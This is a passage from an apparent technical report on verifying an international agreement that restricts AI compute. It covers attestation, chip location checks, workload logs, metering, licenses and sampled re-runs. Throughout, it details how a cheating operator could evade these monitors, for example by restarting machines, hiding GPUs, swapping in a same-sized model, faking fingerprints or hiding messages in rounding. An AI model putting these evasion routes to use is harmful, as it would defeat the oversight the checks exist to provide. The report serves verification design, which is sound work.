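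A more ordinary way to cheat is to restart the machine. The prover could answer the verifier's request at noon, shut down the approved virtual machine, run the named model all afternoon and restore the approved virtual machine before the next request. More frequent requests would leave less time for this. The virtual machine could also keep the secret half of the key *K* only in its protected memory and use it to answer the verifier every minute. If the virtual machine shuts down, the key is lost, and the next one to start will have a different key. The same should apply to the GPU, since a reset deletes the keys it shares with the driver and wipes its memory. The approved software would have to watch for GPU resets and report them.

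The software that manages the server can still start a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring, as Gloria Z points out. The two virtual machines are isolated from each other, so the approved one's report stays valid and contains no trace of the second. Suppose a server has eight GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and an approved virtual machine uses four of them and produces an accurate report. The prover can then use the other four to run a 4-bit copy of the named model in a second virtual machine, since that copy needs only three GPUs.

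Gloria Z estimates how much training hidden chips could do. If a data center has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, hiding 1% of them leaves 10¹⁷ operations per second for secret work. The hidden GPUs would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict training threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Running a finished model takes much less computation. The same 100 GPUs could hold 12 copies of the named model at eight chips per copy, and each copy could start work on the first day.

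The verifier can narrow this gap by accounting for GPUs instead of virtual machines. Every GPU on the agreed list has its own identifier, so the verifier can require each one to appear in exactly one current report. It should also forbid the prover from dividing a GPU between virtual machines. Nvidia's template already excludes the company's two methods for doing this, because the tested setup does not support them. Under these rules, a second virtual machine on the server would have no listed GPU to use unless the prover took one from the first. The verifier would need to treat a GPU that stops reporting as a possible violation, even though the cause will sometimes be innocent, such as a broken chip or a power cut.

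Another option is to measure the software that manages the whole server and approve only a version that prevents unapproved virtual machines from starting. This would address the problem more directly, but it would put much more of the prover's software on the allow-list.

### Chips from other makers

A rival may use no Nvidia chips, or may mix them with others. The verifier then has to repeat this process for each type of chip. A manufacturer's support for confidential virtual machines on its ordinary processors does not mean that its AI chips can sign their own reports.

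AMD's server processors can sign reports on confidential virtual machines, and Nvidia's template uses two of these processors to host eight Nvidia GPUs. AMD's reports cover the virtual machine, not the GPUs. If the prover replaced the GPUs with AMD's own AI chips, such as the MI300X, the verifier would need a separate report from each chip, as well as AMD's certificates and expected hashes for those chips.

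Amazon also designs AI chips, called Trainium. The Amazon enclaves in Gloria Z's example can show that a customer's exact software image is running, which helps with the host side of the problem. A verifier would still have to establish what a Trainium chip can report about itself and how Amazon ties that report to the enclave's. Google offers more to build on, because its design for private AI services includes enclave support for its own AI chips, called TPUs, according to Gloria Z. A treaty would need details that a private AI service can leave to Google, such as whether an outside government can obtain a fresh report from every chip. Google and Amazon also run many of their own chips, so the company that issues the keys may be the one whose data centers are under inspection.

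Huawei's Ascend chips are likely to matter most in an agreement with China, because US export controls have pushed Chinese companies towards domestic hardware. Nothing that an American verifier had established about Nvidia's GPUs would carry over. The verifier would have to learn from Huawei how an Ascend chip stores its key, what the chip measures as it starts, whether it includes a fresh nonce in its reports and how to detect a chip in debugging mode. The United States and China would then each have to decide whether to trust keys from the other's chipmaker.

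Nvidia's GPUs, switches and network cards all use SPDM, an industry standard for exchanging measurements and certificates between devices. If other manufacturers follow the standard, the verifier can use similar software to collect their reports. It would still have to examine what each manufacturer chose to measure, because a standard format doesn't prevent a report from leaving things out.

In a mixed data center, the negotiators should probably sort the chips by whether they can sign a complete report. The chips that can sign one could do the flexible work, and the rest could stay switched off or operate under closer physical supervision. Otherwise the prover could run the named model on the chips that can't sign a complete report.

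### Which chip, and where

The agreement lists chips by serial number, but a report identifies a chip by its key, so someone has to match the two. Inspectors could do this on a first visit by sending each GPU a nonce and recording the identifier in its reply next to the serial number on its case. In a server with eight GPUs, it isn't obvious which one answered, so the inspectors could remove one GPU at a time and see which identifier disappears.

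After the visit, a valid reply shows that the same key is still in use, but the chip could be anywhere with a network connection. This matters because inspectors and network taps cover only particular buildings, so they cannot monitor a chip that has been moved elsewhere, even if it keeps reporting.

The leading remote method measures how long the chip takes to answer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and waits for an authenticated reply. No signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives after time *t*, the chip's distance from the landmark is therefore at most

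*ct* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light and the division by 2 allows for the return journey. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip no more than 150 kilometers away. The prover can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up to make the chip seem closer. Several landmarks around the site narrow the area further. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and Nvidia could add the feature through a firmware update.

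Location verification of this kind is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a September 2026 assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,250 square miles, about twice the area of Greater London. The method therefore cannot reliably distinguish neighboring data centers, and it cannot show who is using a chip.

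CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that timed messages, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads, are the most robust and feasible way to locate chips, though it warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. The paper studies chip smuggling, where the question is often whether a chip is in the country its buyer named, and locating the chip to within twenty miles can be enough to answer that. Under a treaty, the chips are supposed to be in the prover's own country, and the prover could move eight of them to a basement across town without the landmarks detecting it.

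Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. The owner installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data about the GPUs to Nvidia. Nvidia introduced it as an optional service for managing data centers. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported at the time that the software could estimate a GPU's location from communication delays. PC Guide compared its accuracy to looking up the location of an internet address. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use the tool, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far.

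Fleet Intelligence also checks attestation reports, once a day or on request. The evidence goes to an Nvidia service, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia supports these checks on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, while the older Hopper GPUs get only the monitoring. Daily checks would be far too infrequent for a treaty, and a pass would mean only that the GPU was genuine and had the expected firmware. The tool could still help the verifier keep an inventory and notice when a chip drops out of contact.

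These location checks assume that the reply comes from the listed chip. If the prover extracted a chip's secret key, it could leave a small computer at the declared site to answer the landmarks while the chip worked elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by physical differences in its hardware instead of by its key. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but a treaty would need it to work on many thousands of chips whose owner was trying to fool it. Until then, an inspector who returns at short notice and checks the serial numbers and keys in the racks can locate the chips far more precisely than landmarks can.

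## Recording and metering every workload

A signed report describes a chip at one moment, and an inspection covers one day, so verifying a claim about three months requires an account of what every listed chip did in between.

### Snapshots during training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips write part of this account themselves. The scheme has four steps:

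1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip.
2. The firmware copies the chip's share of the weights to the host processor, for the prover to store, and computes the hash of that copy.
3. It saves the hash in memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and the chip cannot resume work until the server acknowledges it.
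4. Later, the prover has to produce the weights that match the hash, along with a *training transcript* of the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The two sides then check whether that training would have led to those weights.

The timing has to be random because a prover that knew the schedule could swap in permitted weights just before each snapshot. For large training runs, snapshots can be rare. Shavit assumed an average of one per chip every ten days. At that rate, inspecting 771 of an owner's 100,000 chips each year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end.

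### When the weights stay fixed

Training changes the weights at every step, so a snapshot matches no file that the verifier has seen before. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, and Shavit calls it a particularly straightforward case. With an allow-list, the verifier only has to look up the hash of a chip's weights. If the hash is on the list, the prover doesn't need a transcript. If it isn't, the prover has to explain what the chip was holding. Each chip holds only a slice of a large model, so the list must include a hash for every slice under every approved way of dividing the model.

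Since one copy of *M* fits on eight chips, 771 random inspections a year among 100,000 chips would have only about a 6% chance of reaching any of those eight. The chips would therefore have to send every hash to the verifier. Even then, eight chips that each take a snapshot every ten days have a 55% chance of recording *M* if it runs for a full day, and a 3% chance if it runs for an hour. To have a 95% chance of recording an hour's use, each chip would need to take a snapshot about every 2 hours and 40 minutes, 90 times as often as Shavit assumed.

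The firmware also has to find the weights. A chip's memory also holds temporary results, which change constantly, so a hash of the whole memory would match nothing on the list. If the firmware hashes only the region the prover points to, the prover can put a permitted model there and *M* somewhere else. A permitted model of 100 billion weights takes 100 gigabytes at one byte each, and a server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has room for both. Shavit suggests saving a copy of the program with each snapshot, so that analysts can later work out where the program kept its weights.

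Shavit also leaves open how to recognize other uses of the chips, such as climate modeling, and would exempt some chips from the scheme until someone finds a reliable method. This exemption may be tolerable for a rule about huge training runs, but in our case the exempt chips could run *M*.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose a fuller record, in which the chips sign a certificate for each job. When the prover loads a job, it declares in a fixed format whether the job is training or inference, and where the weights, training data and users' inputs will be. The code it loads counts as its declaration of the program. The chip's system software (its firmware and operating system) compares the declarations with the code and with how data moves during the job, or saves evidence for the verifier to compare later. The system software then signs the certificate with a key that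 the prover should not be able to read. A certificate for inference ties particular outputs to a particular model and particular inputs.

All of this relies on *secure boot*, the signature checks at start-up that keep the prover from replacing the system software with a version that writes no certificates. The prover could also connect an unmonitored chip to the monitored ones and run the forbidden part of the work on it. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip require proof that its neighbors run the same software, or that the main processor list every participating chip in the certificate.

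*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for AI on devices outside data centers, specifies a detailed certificate for every answer. The certificate contains the time to the millisecond, hashes of the question, the answer and the list of weight files, the device's identifier, the level of compression and the version of the inference engine. Data-center chips could use similar fields, but a treaty should replace the plain hash of the question with a cryptographic commitment, so that nobody can identify the question by hashing guesses.

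*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also records the intermediate results that pass between blocks of the model's layers, along with their hashes. This takes a lot of storage. If each layer passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, recording them at one boundary takes 16 megabytes for every thousand tokens. A prover that can reproduce these numbers exactly on request could keep only the hashes.

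Some of the software exists. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system by EQTY Lab in which the built-in keys of the host processor and the GPU sign a record of the starting software and a temporary key. The temporary key then signs any code or data the machine loads later, which extends a single attestation report into a running record.

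How soon a treaty could use such records depends on the attacker. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates attested inference as near-term and estimates that companies could meet a legal requirement for it within two to three years by adapting existing equipment. It found that Google's Gemini service and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer attested inference to customers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious, saying that AI chips need further research before governments could rely on such methods.

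Baker and colleagues list four open problems for the version built into the chips:

- checking the program and finding the weights and data when the prover tries to disguise them
- checking that a manufactured chip matches its published design
- developing open, well-tested designs for the security features
- getting chipmakers to adopt those designs

The first of these matters most here, since a prover that wants to run *M* has every reason to disguise it.

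### Making deletions visible

Signed certificates are of little use if the prover can throw away the awkward ones. A *hash chain* exposes such deletions. Whenever the chip adds an entry *e*ᵢ, it updates a running hash,

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

so the latest value depends on every entry and on their order. Suppose a chip's three entries for Monday are a session of the permitted model *P*, a session of *M* and an idle period, and the verifier already has *h*₃. If the prover deletes the entry for *M*, the remaining two give a different final value. The prover could still drop entries made since the verifier last received a value, so the chips should send one every few minutes.

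A *hash tree* makes a long record easier to examine. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one value remains, which it sends to the verifier. To prove that an entry is in the record, the prover supplies the entry and the neighboring hash at each level. For about a million entries, this takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the other entries stay secret. If the entries are numbered consecutively, the verifier can request any entry by number, and the prover has to produce an entry with that number.

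Neither structure can reveal a job that the chip never recorded, or a certificate that the prover removed before it reached the record. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to show that no certificate is missing. A chip could count its certificates, including those for unfinished jobs, in storage where the number can only increase. If the count is 5,018 and the prover presents 5,017 certificates, one is missing. Alternatively, the chip could hold its certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The verifier would give the chip a password at start-up, and a chip that can still return the password hasn't restarted since. The verifier could also compare the certified work with a metered total, or have the chips slow down unless they hand over their certificates regularly.

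### Idle chips and silent chips

A chip that produces no certificates for six hours may have been idle, or it may have been running *M* under other software. The verifier can distinguish these cases if the chip must also report when it is idle. Every minute, for example, the chip could sign a message containing its next entry number, the time since it started, its meter readings and a fresh nonce from the verifier. Messages from an idle chip keep arriving and show almost no change in its arithmetic meters, while a chip that stops reporting leaves a gap.

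After a network fault, the chip can fill the gap by sending the missing messages late, and an unbroken chain shows that it kept recording. A chip without power can't record anything, so the verifier needs a counter that keeps its value when the chip is off. Baker and colleagues propose one that advances with every clock cycle in which the chip runs without approved firmware. If the counter's value is the same before and after the gap, the chip did not run unapproved firmware during it.

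Another proposal is to send each chip queries, at random times, that only a chip with the right firmware could answer quickly enough. This may be impossible in data centers that the owner has cut off from outside networks for security. An electricity meter outside the chip would give a cruder check on whether the chip was really off.

### Metering the work

A meter counts work whether or not anyone has declared it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists seven quantities that a chip could meter, many of which modern GPUs already track:

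| What the meter counts | The work it reflects |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point arithmetic units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer arithmetic units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Weights, intermediate results and batches of training data |
| Data moved between AI chips | Training or inference spread over several chips |
| Data moved over the connection to the host | Saving versions of a model, distributed training, loading data |
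| Energy | How heavily the hardware is working |
| Clock cycles | How heavily the hardware is working |

The chip should ideally take the readings inside a protected area and sign them with its own key. The verifier then adds up the readings and compares the total with what the declared jobs need.

Suppose that eight chips serve *P*, with its 100 billion weights, for one day. Inference takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The record lists a billion tokens of questions and answers, so the declared work needs about

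2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

The meters show 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and the prover has to explain the other 5 × 10¹⁹. Part of the excess may have a legitimate cause. The two-operations rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, and real software repeats or wastes some calculations. If the two sides have tested *P* and agreed that such extras never exceed 10%, the extras explain at most 2 × 10¹⁹ operations and leave at least 3 × 10¹⁹ unexplained. *M* has a trillion weights and needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token if it uses all of them, so 3 × 10¹⁹ operations would be enough for 15 million tokens, or roughly 11 million words. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token could produce much more text with the same number of operations.

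The verifier should demand an explanation for an excess of this size. But if *P*'s real extras were close to zero, the prover could run 10 million tokens of *M* a day within the agreed 10%.

Counting hours instead of operations would leave even more room. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's useful output can range from below 1% to about 90% of its theoretical maximum, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They therefore estimate the hours that the declared work explains as

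declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per hour × assumed efficiency).

If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and the verifier assumes 40% efficiency, the declared 2 × 10²⁰ operations would take about 139 chip-hours. Eight chips have 192 chip-hours in a day. The prover could have spent the other 53 on *M*, but an honest prover could show the same gap if its software were slower than the verifier assumed.

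The prover could also inflate the declared total by listing requests that *P* never answered or by counting some requests twice. The totals would then match, so the verifier would have to look for duplicates and re-run a sample of the jobs to discover the fraud.

### Models of similar size

The number of operations depends on how many weights a model has and how its layers fit together, not on the values of the weights. If the prover has a permitted model with the same design as *M*, it can declare that model and run *M* instead. For the same amount of text, the arithmetic, the memory traffic and the traffic between chips would all match the declaration. Energy use might differ slightly, but probably not enough to show which model ran.

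Meters therefore help with completeness but do little for accuracy. To find out which weights the chips used, the verifier needs hashes of the weights or a way to reproduce the outputs.

### Records from outside the chip

The verifier may not trust the prover's chips to meter themselves. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip served a model, trained one or sat idle. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged anything that looked different. On a test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes in which the chip alternated between training and serving, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

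The detector's accuracy depended on its reference recordings, which a verifier would have to make on the prover's own chips. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed all the training in a run where training and serving shared the chip, and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

All the AI work in the experiment used one small model design with 168 million weights, and the prohibited activity was training. A treaty verifier would have to detect that the chip was serving *M* instead of *P*, which seems much harder to see in the electrical current than training.

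Another design records traffic at the edge of the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every cable to the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes and their timestamps. Simple optical splitters let the prover see everything that the verifier receives. The prover stores the traffic and must later show that its declared jobs account for it.

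These taps would make it hard to send *M*'s answers out of the building unnoticed, though they would not stop *M* from running inside it. The design depends on physical monitoring to prevent anyone from carrying the answers out by another route. It does not stop users from hiding messages in their questions, and it relies on other research to make computations repeatable enough to check. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

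### Licenses that run out

A record helps the verifier discover a violation afterwards. A license can also stop the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that chipmakers could add to existing chips with a firmware update. The license is a small signed file that names one chip, has its own number and grants an allowance of clock cycles. The chip uses it as follows:

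1. When it starts, the chip checks the signature, its own identifier and the license number, which must be higher than any it has used before.
2. It stores the new number, so that nobody can use the same license twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
3. It counts the allowance down as it works.
4. At zero, it stops and asks for another license.

Petrie's sample license grants 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use.

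With a valid license, however, the chip can run *M* as easily as *P*. The license becomes useful for a shutdown agreement if renewal depends on the workload record. The prover would hand over the week's certificates, reconcile them with the meters and only then receive the next license. A chip with an incomplete record could keep working for a week at most, unless the prover had saved up licenses. Petrie suggests that chips prove they have used their old licenses before they get new ones.

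Whoever signs the licenses can shut down the other state's data centers by refusing to renew their licenses. Few governments would give a rival that power. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators. Baker and colleagues describe an option that may be easier to negotiate, in which a few of the prover's own chips issue the licenses and the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would then learn of every license without being able to refuse any.

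Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, with deployment possible within a year and a more secure hardware version in two to four years. Several weaknesses remained:

- The prover might tamper with the meter, avoid the usage checks or disable the mechanism that stops the chip.
- Someone might steal the key that signs the licenses or the firmware.
- The chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off.
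- The secure storage for license numbers may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each license used up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years of weekly renewals.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also raises open questions about which quantities to meter, how much work each license should allow, and how to manage licenses for hundreds of thousands of chips.

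### Approval before each job

An allow-list works better if the chips block any program that isn't on it. Shavit describes a strict version in which a server that the verifier trusts checks and signs each program, and the chip's firmware runs only signed programs. Apple uses a similar method to control which apps run on its phones. For a served model, the signature would have to cover the weights too. The chips could then check the signature automatically every time a job starts, so the prover wouldn't have to wait for a rival's permission several times a day.

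Petrie and Aarne consider having the developer describe every operation and data transfer before the job begins. A monitoring processor would check this description against the rules, then confirm that the chip followed it. This suits models that perform the same operations on every input. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token determines which part of the model handles it, so the developer can't list the operations in advance in a standard description. The software would have to declare them one by one as they happen.

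A simpler option is to let developers use the chips only through tools that do not let them program forbidden workloads. Developers would have to adapt their programs, much as they would under an allow-list.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take about 20 person-years to create a language for describing workloads and a system for checking the descriptions, plus about 4 for a tool that translates existing programs into the language. They have not yet established exactly when chips execute instructions and update memory, and a check at the wrong moment could miss a violation or slow down legitimate work.

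### The guarantee processor

The proposal for *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, would put recording, metering and licensing into a *guarantee processor*, the monitoring processor sealed in with each AI chip. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be open, so that rival states can examine it without asking a chipmaker to reveal the design of the AI chip.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to place the guarantee processor on the path that carries data and instructions into and out of the chip. It would have several functions:

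- It records what the chip does, including hashes of memory snapshots taken at random, as in Shavit's scheme.
- It repeats a small sample of the chip's calculations to check that the declared operations really took place. For this it would need roughly 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip.
- It encrypts traffic and controls the keys, and so determines which other chips can read the data.
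- It signs a statement that the work met a rule, without revealing the details of the work.
- It stops the chip if the license expires or the firmware is too old.

Updates could require signatures from an agreed number of states, so that neither side could change the rules alone.

The processors would also meter work across many chips without counting it twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only running totals, the first would end up with 5,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every contributing chip, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The list of counts travels with the data and is about 30 megabytes for a million sources. Under a shutdown agreement, the counts could show that an answer took ten times as many operations as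 *P* would need.

A complete log of operations would be much larger. By one estimate, each chip would add 10 kilobytes per second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte per second. The guarantee processors would have to share the work of checking it.

The network card may be the quickest place to add a guarantee processor, because data-center operators can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. This position works well for large training runs, whose servers constantly exchange data through their network cards. A copy of *M* that fits in one server is harder to monitor from there. The card could monitor questions and answers sent over the network, but the chips would exchange their intermediate results over links inside the server, and the prover could load the weights from a local disk. The guarantee processor would have to read the chips' memory directly, and Petrie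 and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

They suggest a program costing $10 million to $100 million, including 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor. They expect deployment within two to four years if the equipment is easy to add to existing hardware. If chipmakers have to build it into their designs, 3.7 to 7.9 years could pass before the new chips displace the old ones in advanced AI work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

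Petrie and Aarne are most uncertain about how easily the device would fit into current data centers. They don't know how often AI chips need maintenance or how far operators could reduce it, which matters because each repair might require opening a sealed enclosure. They also ask whether an attacker who can falsify the memory readings, but not the network traffic, could fake the record of an entire job. A copy of *M* running inside a single server would produce very little network traffic to check the record against.

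## Checking the record by re-running or proving samples

A record with no gaps can still list the permitted model *P* when the chips ran *M*, and meters can't detect this if the two models have the same design. To catch it, the verifier has to test whether *P* gives the recorded answers, either by having a machine repeat the work (*recomputation*) or by asking the prover for a cryptographic proof. Either method would take too much computation to apply to every entry, so the verifier checks a random sample.

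### How many entries to check

Suppose that a share *f* of the entries are false, and that a check always exposes a false one. One random pick misses the false entries with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* independent picks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, (1 − *f*)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*).

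| False share of the record | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A verifier needs about 3 ÷ *f* samples to catch a false share of *f*, and the length of the record makes almost no difference. Catching a false share of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples, whether the record has a million entries or a trillion.

One copy of *M* is a much smaller share than that. If it runs on eight of 100,000 listed chips, *f* is 0.008%, and the verifier needs about 37,400 samples for a 95% chance of catching it. At 3,000 samples a day, the chance is 21% after the first day and passes 95% on the thirteenth. If *M* runs for only six hours, that day's samples have about a 6% chance of catching it. Sampling is therefore much more likely to expose a lasting violation than a brief one.

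These figures assume that every entry covers the same amount of chip time. Otherwise the prover could log a week of *M* as a single entry among thousands of short ones. The prover also has to commit to the record before the verifier draws the sample. If it can't produce the data behind a sampled entry, the verifier has to count that entry as a failure, or the prover could claim to have lost the data for any entry that would expose it.

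Honest entries will sometimes fail too, for instance because of a memory error. If one honest entry in 10,000 fails, a sample of 2,995 has a 26% chance of containing at least one such failure. The two sides need an agreed way to investigate a mismatch before anyone treats it as a violation.

### Running the work again

To check an entry by recomputation, the two sides could proceed as follows:

1. The prover puts the question, the recorded answer, the weights and the settings into a checking machine.
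2. The machine confirms that these match the prover's commitments and that the hash of the weights is on the allow-list.
3. It runs the model on the question.
4. It compares the result with the recorded answer and reports only whether they match.

The settings have to include the *seed*, the starting value for the random numbers the software uses to choose among likely next tokens. Someone other than the prover should supply the seed, or the prover could try many seeds until *P* gave an answer containing a hidden message.

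Checking an answer can be much faster than generating it one token at a time. The checking machine already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in a single pass and compute which token the model would have produced at each position.

The prover can store what this requires in little space. At 4 bytes per token, a billion tokens take up 4 gigabytes, and the prover needs only one copy of each approved model, however many entries used it. Storing the model's intermediate results as well would take far more space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the final layer's results alone would take 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each to a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

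A match is weak evidence if the prover can declare any program. It could submit one that prints a stored answer from *M*, and a re-run would reproduce that answer. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for two properties. The declared work must give the declared result, and it must be infeasible to produce such a declaration without doing the work. The allow-list helps with the second property because it fixes both the program and the weights. For large-scale inference, Baker and colleagues would also require the model to have a declared training history.

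It is harder to decide who should own the checking machine. If the prover owns it, no secrets leave the prover's control, but the prover might rig the machine to report a match. If the verifier owns it, the verifier can trust the result, but the prover has to load its weights and its users' questions into a rival's computer. The verifier's machine could stand in the prover's building with a tightly restricted outgoing connection. If it could still leak 1,000 bits per second, a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to escape, but a 2,000-character question would take 16 seconds. Restricting the connection protects the weights much better than it protects users' questions or a clever idea that fits on one page. Alternatively, each side could run the check on a separate machine that it trusts, and the two could compare results.

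### Why honest results can differ

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because each 4 is lost to rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

A GPU adds thousands of numbers at once by splitting them into groups, and the grouping depends on the type of chip and the software. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same calculation yields 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. Such a difference usually has no visible effect, but when two possible next tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the software picks. Every later token may then change too.

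Most of this variation is predictable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that two cards of the same type gave results identical to the last bit if they ran the same software with the same settings. The only random cause in its tests was a type of operation in which parts of the chip add to the same total in an unpredictable order. This occurred only in certain routines for compressed models, and the software offered an alternative that avoided it.

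The *batch size*, the number of requests that the chips process together, is the setting that changes from moment to moment. A different batch size can make the software group its additions differently. The content of other users' requests did not affect the results, so the prover can make its results repeatable by logging the batch size, a single whole number, at each step.

Exact repetition also matters because if the verifier has to accept small mismatches, the prover can hide messages in them, or alter the software and blame the mismatches on rounding. An unreported request can cause an unexpected change in the last few bits, but not always. Some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size had no effect when the model processed texts longer than about 4,000 tokens in a single pass.

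### Making results match, or allowing for differences

One remedy is software that always adds in the same order. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab built a version whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch size, but this reduced throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek, however, reports minimal overhead for its own version. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a commercial service for verifiable inference, also reports a negligible loss.

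Not all of these figures cover a re-run on a different type of chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of additions across GPU types. RepOps added less than 30% to the time for large matrix multiplications, but about 60% to the time for running a Llama model with a billion weights on an A100.

To allow exact re-runs, the prover can log its configuration instead of freezing everything from the chips to the driver to the inference engine. Each log entry would name the versions in use at the time, and the prover would keep old versions only for as long as the verifier could still challenge the entries that name them. This is the best reply to data-center operators, who could object that exact re-runs force them to freeze their systems when the allow-list already slows down their updates.

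The verifier may not need the old chips either. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. Its results matched the GPUs' for a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. Someone would have to extend the program to every new chip and every major software library, and a model with a trillion weights would be much slower to emulate. Emulation is therefore better suited to an occasional dispute than to thousands of routine checks.

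A checker can also accept approximate matches. TOPLOC, the method by Ong and colleagues, saves a short fingerprint of the largest values in the model's last layer. It uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them less than small ones. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the full values would need. The checker processes the text again, recalculates the values and accepts differences below set limits. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than the original inference. In tests with three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion weights, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms, even when the checker used a different type of GPU.

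These tests covered the shortcuts that a company might take to save money. A treaty prover could instead have *M* write an answer, pass the finished text through *P* once and save *P*'s fingerprint. The re-run would then match, because *P* computes nearly the same values for a text whether or not it generated that text. So the verifier also has to check that *P* would have chosen those tokens. *DiFR* (2025) does this by repeating the random choices with a shared seed. It tolerates rounding differences, but nobody has yet tested it with *speculative decoding*, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to accept or reject.

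An approximate check of this kind is probably enough to distinguish *M* from *P*, because two separately trained models will predict different next tokens far more often than rounding could cause. Exact matches become more important if *P* is closely related to *M*, or if the verifier also wants to rule out hidden messages.

Verde (Arun et al.) resolves disputes between two parties who get different results. Both save hashes of their intermediate results, then compare them to find the first step that differs and the first operation that differs within it. A referee repeats only this operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. Verde guarantees the right answer if at least one party is honest and both use software such as RepOps. Under a treaty, the two parties would be the prover and the verifier, and the disputed operation would be small enough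 for each to check on equipment it trusts. The verifier's machine would still need access to the weights to do its share of the work.

### Proving an answer without showing the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the verifier check an answer without a machine that has access to the weights. The prover publishes a commitment to *P*'s weights, runs the model, and produces a file proving that the committed weights give that answer to the question asked. The file reveals nothing else about the weights.

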